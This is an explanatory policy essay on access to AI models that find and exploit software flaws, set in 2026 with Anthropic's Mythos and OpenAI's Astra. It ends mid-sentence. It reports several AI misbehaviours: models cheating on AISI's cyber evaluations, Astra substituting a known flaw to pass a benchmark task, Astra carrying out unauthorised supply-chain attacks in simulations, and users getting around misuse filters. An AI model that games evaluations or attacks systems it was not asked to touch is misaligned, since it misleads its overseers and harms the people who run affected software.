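# Should AI labs sell their most dangerous cyber capabilities only to governments?

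## Models that find and exploit software flaws, and the ways to limit who buys them

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026 some of these models became able to find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks against them, with little or no human help. Anthropic responded in April by giving its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. OpenAI put its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on general sale in September but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

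Both companies wanted defenders to have these abilities before attackers did. People disagree about who should count as a defender: governments alone; governments and the firms that run power grids, banks and other critical systems; anyone who can prove a defensive purpose; or the public. Much of the disagreement depends on what happens between the discovery of a flaw and its repair.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

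A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls and routers and has a reputation for security.

The mistake was in how OpenBSD tracks data lost between two computers. It keeps a list of gaps, meaning stretches of data that it has sent and the other computer has not yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, the code deletes the gaps it covers and, if necessary, adds a new one at the end of the list. The code checked that the end of the acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could send a start value roughly two billion (2^31) positions away from any real one. OpenBSD compared positions by subtracting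 one 32-bit number from another and checking the sign of the result. At that distance the subtraction overflows, so the code treated the start value as both below the gap and above everything acknowledged so far. It deleted the only gap in the list, then crashed the machine by trying to attach a new gap to the deleted entry.

One software flaw went unnoticed for 27 years. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, and it has no patch.

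Anthropic's researchers found the OpenBSD flaw with a fairly simple routine. They put the program and its source code in a container without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the problem. To keep many copies of the model from finding the same bug, the researchers pointed each copy at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most promising. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

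An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to break into or damage a system. In this case the exploit is easy once the flaw is understood, because the attacker can crash the machine repeatedly by sending the malformed acknowledgement. Taking control of a machine is usually much harder than crashing it, because modern systems have several layers of defence and the attacker must get through each one. The research group Epoch AI therefore treats finding flaws and developing exploits as separate capabilities, though a successful attack needs both.

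A well-meaning finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers and keeps it secret while they write a patch, a corrected version of the code. To avoid overloading maintainers, Anthropic has another copy of the model check each report, then pays outside professionals to confirm the most serious ones before it contacts anyone. Anthropic commits to publishing the details within 135 days of the report. OpenBSD's developers have fixed the flaw in their software, but by April maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found.

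A patch protects only the machines that run it. Just Security, a US law and policy site, reports in *Too Dangerous to Deploy* that patches are usually installed weeks to months after release. During that time, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out the flaw. Mythos Preview could do this alone, starting from a flaw's public catalogue number and the identifier of the code change that fixed it. One of its Linux exploits, which relied partly on a flaw that developers had fixed in October 2024, gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It took under a day and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that such work used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. Slow installation is therefore much more dangerous now.

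### Why one skill serves both sides

Attackers and defenders look for flaws in the same way, by reading code and testing guesses, and differ only in what they do with what they find. Writing exploits has honest uses too. A maintainer with hundreds of bug reports needs to know which flaws an attacker could really use, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is one of them.

A lab cannot easily build a model that is good at fixing software flaws but not at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and unsupervised work, which also made the model better at writing patches.

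A lab can add a misuse filter by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by running a separate monitoring system that blocks them. OpenAI explains in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the general version will review code for security problems and write patches, but will refuse to write even a proof-of-concept exploit, the minimal demonstration that a flaw is real. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction also blocks some defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

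It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders gain more from these models. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities. One reason is presumably that a good exploit took scarce expert time. If models can produce exploits with little expert time, that accidental protection disappears.

Carlini and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software millions of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them heavily. Anthropic's researchers expect language models to eventually become similarly useful to defenders, after a difficult transition in which attackers could gain the advantage if labs are careless about release. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer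 produces crashes and leaves the exploit to a human expert, whereas Mythos Preview can produce both.

### What the 2026 models can do

The best-known figure for Mythos Preview comes from an Anthropic test in which the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits 181 times. It got partial control of the processor in 29 further attempts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them all in version 148 before the test.

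The difference between the two models is striking, but the result is weaker evidence about attacks on real users because the test left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised page away from the rest of the computer. The 181 figure is also a count of successful attempts, not separate flaws.

In another of Anthropic's tests, the models also had to find the flaws. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten separate, fully patched programs. Even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

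All of that is a company's account of its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran independent checks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers short puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, and a longer simulation of an attack on a company network. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The network simulation has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI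 concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them.

Success rates rose within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the original Mythos Preview. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already on sale to the public.

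AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. It estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both new models then exceeded that trend by so much that AISI could no longer measure them properly with its longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours.

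Two academic benchmarks released in May allow a rough comparison with later results. ExploitBench consists of 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and gives full marks only when the model can run arbitrary code in the engine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview did this on 21 of the 41 flaws, and that no other model they tested did it on any. On ExploitGym, a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

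By September OpenAI's Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but that result overstates its ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. On this more reliable test, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. During testing, Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

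Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems (those with extra defences) without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

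The main evidence is a pair of long experiments on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, and supervised it for safety without offering hints. After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that broke out of a widely used browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of its production defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the second experiment, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

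An outside test gives a more mixed picture. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Some of the difference from OpenAI's own result may be due to effort, since few evaluations give 64 agents 41 hours on one browser. Still, OpenAI's definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the company describes only two in any detail. The rating seems to be a cautious judgement about a model at or near the threshold.

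Other models are not far behind. OpenAI's launch figures put Astra at 42.4% on a slightly smaller version of ExploitGym, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4% and Claude Opus 5 at 22.0%. (Mythos Preview's 157 of 898 works out at about 17%, but under a two-hour limit that OpenAI did not apply.)

In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to treat any single score with some suspicion. On 28 September it reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people later install. Checking the buyer's identity does not address that risk, because the model can carry out such an attack without the buyer asking for it.

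### The choices open to a lab

Labs have held models back before. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months, citing fears of misuse. For a model with cyber capabilities, a lab's options range from keeping it in-house to publishing its files.

| Choice | Who can use the capability | What control the lab keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No sale | The lab's own staff | Full control; it can still find flaws and report them |
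| Governments only | State agencies | Whatever monitoring and cut-off rights the contract allows |
| Restricted sale | Governments and vetted operators or makers of critical systems | Monitoring of a short list of known customers |
| Verified-defender access | Anyone who proves their identity and a defensive purpose | Monitoring of many customers, and power to expel them |
| General release | Anyone, as far as the misuse filters allow | Blocking of requests and closing of accounts |
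| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's files | None after publication |

In practice, labs combine these options. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the programme that first distributed Mythos Preview, is closest to restricted sale, although its launch partners were companies rather than governments. By June the preview had gone to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), while the public got Fable 5. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a form of verified-defender access and runs alongside the filtered model that everyone can buy. Labs therefore often decide which functions each customer gets, and can sell the same model under several rows of the table at once.

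Every row above open weights describes an attempt to create or preserve a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one. The general strategy is called differential access, in which a lab shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous.

"Promote access" suits lower-risk capabilities. The lab offers them openly, perhaps with subsidies or early access for defenders who would otherwise be slow to adopt them. "Manage access" is for medium-risk capabilities. Customers have to prove who they are, and the lab controls which functions each one can use. It makes sense here to favour defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous capabilities, such as those that would give a user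 the offensive power of a state. Only a few defenders get access, after strict vetting and under constant monitoring. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments have access.

The choice also depends on how critical the customer is to everyone else's security and whether it can handle the tool safely. These considerations can conflict. A small water utility may be critical but have nobody on staff who could run such a model or keep it from being stolen.

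That utility could still benefit from the model under deny by default. Whoever holds the model can use it to attack the utility's systems in a controlled test and then give the utility a list of what needs fixing, or can build a weaker tool for wider distribution. The table leaves out this possibility because the utility would receive the results of the model's work, not access to the model. The holder needs the staff and the will to do this work for others, and even then strict limits sacrifice some of the defensive benefit that wider use would bring.

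### Main access decisions, February to December 2026

- February: OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as "High" in cyber capability, one level below Critical, according to OpenAI.
- 7 April: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to its launch partners and over 40 other organisations, with no plan for general release, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic launches a public version of Mythos that bars cybersecurity use, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026).
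- June, before the 27th: Anthropic withdraws its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export-control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.
- 27 June: Anthropic is restoring Mythos to selected organisations with US government permission, as Moon (2026), in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, reports.
- 7 August: OpenAI slows work on Astra because it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).
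- 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical and reserves its advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios.
- 3 September: OpenAI begins the general release of Astra with strengthened misuse filters, according to OpenAI.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens a three-tier Cyber Verification Program to qualifying security professionals and moves Glasswing members into it, according to Anthropic.
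- 30 November: Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

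## The case for selling only to governments and vetted critical infrastructure

Supporters of restricted sale want labs to sell their most dangerous cyber models only to governments and to vetted companies that run or build critical systems. Their case has four premises:

1. In the wrong hands, the capability would do grave harm.
2. A small set of buyers can fix the software that most people depend on.
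3. A lab can vet and watch a few buyers far better than it can vet and watch many.
4. The head start will last long enough for defenders to make use of it.

If all four are true, the lab should first equip the organisations whose repairs protect everyone else, and sell more widely once those organisations have done the most urgent work.

### What fails if a premise is false

Restricting sales only makes sense if the capability is very dangerous. Just Security expects models like Mythos to bring high-end hacking within reach of many more governments and criminal groups. CyberScoop cites a joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, which concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI. Anthropic suggests that cybercrime already costs around $500 billion a year, though it says the figure is hard to estimate.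 If that figure is right, a 10% increase would add $50 billion a year.

The claim that a few buyers can protect most people assumes that most dangerous flaws are in widely shared software. wolfSSL is a free cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that could forge security certificates, so that an attacker's copy of a bank's website would look genuine. A single fix to the library protects every device that installs it. If most dangerous flaws were in software that only one hospital or factory uses, the chosen buyers would secure their own products and leave everyone else exposed. Anthropic seems to think a few buyers are enough only for the first round of repairs. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need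 the most advanced tools.

Vetting has already failed at least once. By May, according to Just Security, a group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, although the programme then had only about 50 members. If such leaks are common, restricting sales keeps the model from honest defenders without stopping determined thieves. Anthropic can at least cut off an intruder who uses the model on its servers, but someone who copied the model's files could keep using them.

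The head start has to be long enough for defenders to repair the flaws. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users often take weeks or months more to install the patch. Six months is enough to fix a flaw that someone reports promptly, but it may not be enough for thousands of flaws at once, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. If attackers get similar models before most of the flaws are patched, the restriction will mainly have delayed attacks without giving defenders enough time to prevent them.

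The argument also assumes that filters cannot reliably block attacks while allowing defensive work, because a lab with such filters could sell to everyone. Anthropic said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of models like Mythos. It released Fable 5 with filters the following month anyway, and Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that users apparently got around them shortly afterwards.

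### The strong version: a state monopoly

Some people go further and argue that only the state should have certain capabilities, as with heavy weapons. The fullest written defence of this view is probably the economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He wrote it during a dispute in early 2026 over whether Anthropic could limit how the US military used its models. The post is about frontier AI in general, not cyber models in particular.

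Smith argues that a state must have a monopoly on the use of force, because if a private militia could defeat it, the state could no longer make laws or keep the public safe. That is why Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. One bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city. Many people in the AI industry, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, expect frontier AI to become as powerful as a nuclear weapon. In Smith's view, no state can let a company have full control of such a system.

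Smith borrows part of this argument from Ben Thompson, the technology analyst who writes Stratechery. In a passage that Gruber (2026) also quotes, Thompson argues that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy it. He also makes the democratic argument that voters elect the president but not Amodei.

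This is a good argument for giving the state the last word, but a much weaker one for making it the only customer. Thompson would be satisfied if Anthropic left decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, who could then choose to let every bank and hospital buy them. The argument is also about where AI is heading. Thompson says that current models obviously do not yet rival the US military, and a model that can take over a small, weakly defended network is still far less dangerous than a nuclear bomb.

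Models that find software flaws also differ from tanks in that they help the software's developers fix those flaws. Most of these developers work for companies or maintain open-source projects. If a government were the only buyer, it would have to find the flaws itself and report them to the developers, and it might prefer to keep some secret for spying. Labs also cannot cleanly separate the dangerous skill from ordinary programming ability, so a complete state monopoly would deprive everyone else of the best general-purpose coding model unless a filtered version were good enough.

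Smith accepts that keeping ordinary people away from AI agents would sacrifice large productivity gains. Smith compares agents to cars, which people can use to kill crowds but are allowed to own because strict controls would devastate the economy. But Smith suspects the real reason for the lack of regulation of agents is that nobody has yet used one for a spectacular attack.

A reader's comment on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, makes a more careful version of the monopoly argument. The commenter thinks that partnerships between government and companies work well for now, but that the state should have a monopoly over future capabilities much more threatening than hacking, such as designing exotic weapons or persuading people with superhuman skill. On this view, the weapons analogy is sound, but cyber models are not yet dangerous enough to justify a state monopoly.

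The investor David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Sacks was paraphrasing Amodei and complaining that he had alarmed everyone, though Sacks conceded that there was "some truth to it". Anthropic's public announcement described Mythos as a general-purpose model that could help both attackers and defenders.

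The US government then treated these models somewhat like weapons. In June it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Even then, the government was choosing the customers, which gave it less control than being the only customer would.

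In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that the state should own the labs, calling AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman's main complaint is that the companies are deciding how much danger the public must accept. Ackerman's example is a draft bill from Anthropic that would have regulators block a model if it risked more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes these thresholds as permission to do anything less, which is a hostile reading of a rule about when the state should step in. Still, the public cannot see inside the labs and has to take their word about the risks, which is a real problem. Nationalisation would change who makes the decisions, but a state-owned lab could still sell dangerous cyber capabilities to everybody.

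### The moderate version: Project Glasswing

The moderate version includes private companies because they write and run most of the software that needs fixing. Project Glasswing is the main attempt to put this version into practice.

Anthropic launched Glasswing with 11 partners. They included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose products most people use, along with the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to this original group of roughly 50, for a total of roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Some summaries, including TechSpot's, wrongly give 150 as the total.

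The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries mostly absent from the original group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. Anthropic applied the premise about a small set of buyers by choosing organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

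Two public bodies, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Organisations evidently valued access highly, since they spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The US government reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations, and Anthropic says it worked closely with the government before the June expansion.

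Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The rules became more detailed in October, when Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Members keep their existing terms for the models they already use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires organisations in this tier to run background checks, control the devices their staff use, limit outgoing network connections and use phishing-resistant logins. Each organisation can approve up to 25 users, so 200 organisations could have up to 5,000 users between them, which is a lot of people to trust but far fewer than the public.

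Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for this tier. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. They must also explain which work they cannot do with a lower level of access.

One of Anthropic's rules conflicts with the idea of a state monopoly, whose supporters trust the state most. According to the October version of its programme page, the company takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capability or put it to another use.

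**Monitoring.** Customers in the programme must let Anthropic store what they send to the model and what it produces. Automated systems flag possible misuse, and Anthropic's rules require human review of those flags by default. The company bans some activities even at the top tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It can withdraw access at any time.

The claim that a lab can closely watch a small group of buyers is currently less true of some organisations, which have an exemption that lets them use the models with no data retention. They may have good reasons for this, since records of a bank's unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief. But without records, a lab will find it much harder to investigate misuse afterwards. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the records on cloud systems that they control, which might ease this conflict.

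Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits so that members could scan their software without paying at first. After that, it set the price at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In August it added a $35 million fund of credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The subsidies matter because volunteers maintain much of the world's shared code and could not pay these prices.

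Anthropic follows the software industry's usual timetable for disclosing flaws that it finds itself. It publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. A patch that arrives just before the 90-day deadline can therefore delay publication to the 135-day limit. For many flaws that were still open in April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the report. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the company had written it by the time it published the hash.

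Members have looser obligations. They agreed to share information and good practice with one another as far as they are able. That may be enough for vendors, which have a strong reason to fix flaws they find in their own products, but it gives less assurance about a member that finds a flaw in somebody else's software.

### Why cyber suits this policy better than biology

Amodei wrote in June that serious biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks. Just Security argues that Glasswing's approach is uniquely effective for cyber risks, because the same skill can be used to patch almost as readily as to hack. If so, the approach would work less well for models that could help someone design a dangerous virus.

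A defender who finds a software flaw has already done part of the work of repairing it. A maintainer can often write the patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines at almost no cost. Each month of head start for defenders can therefore leave fewer flaws for attackers to find later.

Someone who works out how to make a virus more lethal cannot send out a fix the way a software developer can send out a patch. A vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and manufacture, and people then have to agree to take it. There are also many possible viruses, and protection against one may not work against another. Giving the model to a small group of trusted biologists would still help with research, but a head start of 6 to 12 months would leave most people about as vulnerable as before. A restriction on biological capabilities would have to last much longer than one on cyber capabilities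 to do as much good.

The contrast with biology is one of degree, because many schools, hospitals and utilities run old systems that cannot be patched and can take years to replace. Anthropic already restricts access for biology too. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a model without the public version's cyber and biology safeguards, which Anthropic sells to approved security and life-sciences organisations. In biology, though, the main purpose of vetting is to let legitimate research continue while keeping the capability from everyone else. The hope that defenders will remove the danger before attackers can exploit it is much more plausible for software.

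### The charge that the danger is marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier suspects that Anthropic has exaggerated what Mythos can do, which would weaken the premise about grave harm. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also points out that almost none of the reported flaws had patches, and objects that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without seeing the details. Ackerman mentions a wider suspicion that labs talk about catastrophe to make their products sound powerful before they sell shares to the public.

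Anthropic benefits commercially from the attention, but its product could still be dangerous, so the useful evidence comes from outsiders. AISI's tests, for example, did not depend on Anthropic's word. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This was not a controlled comparison, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, 90.6% turned out to be real, according to checks done mostly by outside security firms. Anthropic worked with those firms, which makes the result less independent than AISI's, but a false-alarm rate below 10% is hard to reconcile with pure hype.

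Schneier's argument is stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Anthropic itself says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The ExploitBench results showed a much wider gap between Mythos and those models in writing exploits. So the strongest reason for restricting Mythos in April was its skill at turning flaws into working attacks. Press coverage that focused on the thousands of flaws it had found largely missed this.

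The secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw would reveal it to attackers, and outsiders will be able to use the hashes to check some of its claims later. Schneier is right that, until then, the public has to take much of what Anthropic says on trust.

Thompson has criticised Anthropic severely, but in Stratechery he accepts that Mythos may well be better at finding and exploiting flaws and that the cautious roll-out was justified. Anthropic has also begun to accept larger commercial costs. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may help Anthropic's reputation for caution, but it leaves the company with no new frontier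 model to sell to the public while competitors keep releasing theirs.

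## The case for selling to every verified defender

Supporters of verified-defender access object to a lab or a government deciding in advance which organisations matter enough to have an unfiltered cyber model, though they agree that it should not be available to everyone who can pay. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters in April that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. He called security a team sport in which every team needs to be able to protect its own systems.

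A criminal gang that wants a ransom can pass over the best-defended bank in the country and attack a local water utility, if the utility will also pay to get its systems back. If only the bank gets the new tools, some attacks will probably move to the utility. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, used local water utilities as his example when he presented the company's approach to federal officials.

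OpenAI makes the fullest written case in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, an action plan from April 2026. OpenAI expects advanced cyber capability to spread worldwide almost regardless of what American labs do, and points out that criminals can already cause harm with mid-range models. If a lab sells only to a few approved partners, most defenders will be unprepared when attackers catch up. OpenAI therefore wants to equip trusted defenders at every level, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or permissive tools.

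Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe*, adds that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack. Saxe wants wider access than OpenAI does, but the point also counts against a short list of customers, because leaving capable defenders off the list gives up part of that advantage.

The case is stronger for independent researchers and small security firms than for the water utility, because they have the skills to use the model but might never qualify as critical infrastructure. OpenAI concedes in its plan that many small hospitals, school districts and utilities could not run these models themselves. It intends to reach them through security companies, industry bodies and programmes supported by CISA, the US cyber defence agency. A lab with a short list of customers could reach them the same way by putting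 those intermediaries on the list.

### From a pilot in February to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer who wants to patch them or from someone who wants to exploit them. A misuse filter that checks only the request has to block some honest work or let some attacks through. OpenAI therefore set out to learn more about the person asking. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

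On 14 April, a week after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less security work and can reverse-engineer compiled programs, which means working out what they do without their source code. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

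OpenAI still started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. US government agencies were not among the first users of GPT-5.4-Cyber, although they would get access first under restricted sale. A week after the launch, OpenAI demonstrated the model to about 50 federal cyber defenders. It also began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. A source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as commercial customers.

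The figures of thousands and hundreds were targets, not counts of people admitted, and OpenAI's current help page for the programme gives no total. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how much broader the programme is than Anthropic's.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it had trained this model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access using a published flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber also built the live attack, tried it on a test server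 and broke in.

In that example the user named a target and offered no proof of permission to attack it. At the most permissive level, OpenAI therefore has to rely on its decision to trust the customer and on whatever its monitoring catches later.

OpenAI described its June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber as both more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In August the company released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained to find zero-days and combine exploits into longer attacks. The newest model in the programme, GPT-6 Cyber, was released on 5 November.

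In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined its models with its coding agent, Codex, according to CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*. The Trusted Access for Cyber programme is now called Daybreak Access.

In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* added funding to the offer, promising $1 billion in subsidised access along with training and technical help. The subsidy runs for six months and is open to state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls on Congress to fund much the same groups.

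### Getting in, and what each tier unlocks

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, and register at least two secure ways of signing in, including a physical security key (a small device that proves its owner is present). OpenAI then turns off password sign-in and codes sent by email or text for that account. After an identity check, OpenAI decides whether to grant access, and it can refuse someone who has completed every step.

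An organisation applies by describing its security work and naming the accounts it wants to use. The person applying has their government ID checked and provides basic business information. Signing a contract with OpenAI does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to switch on the extra functions for particular staff or projects.

OpenAI divides access as follows:

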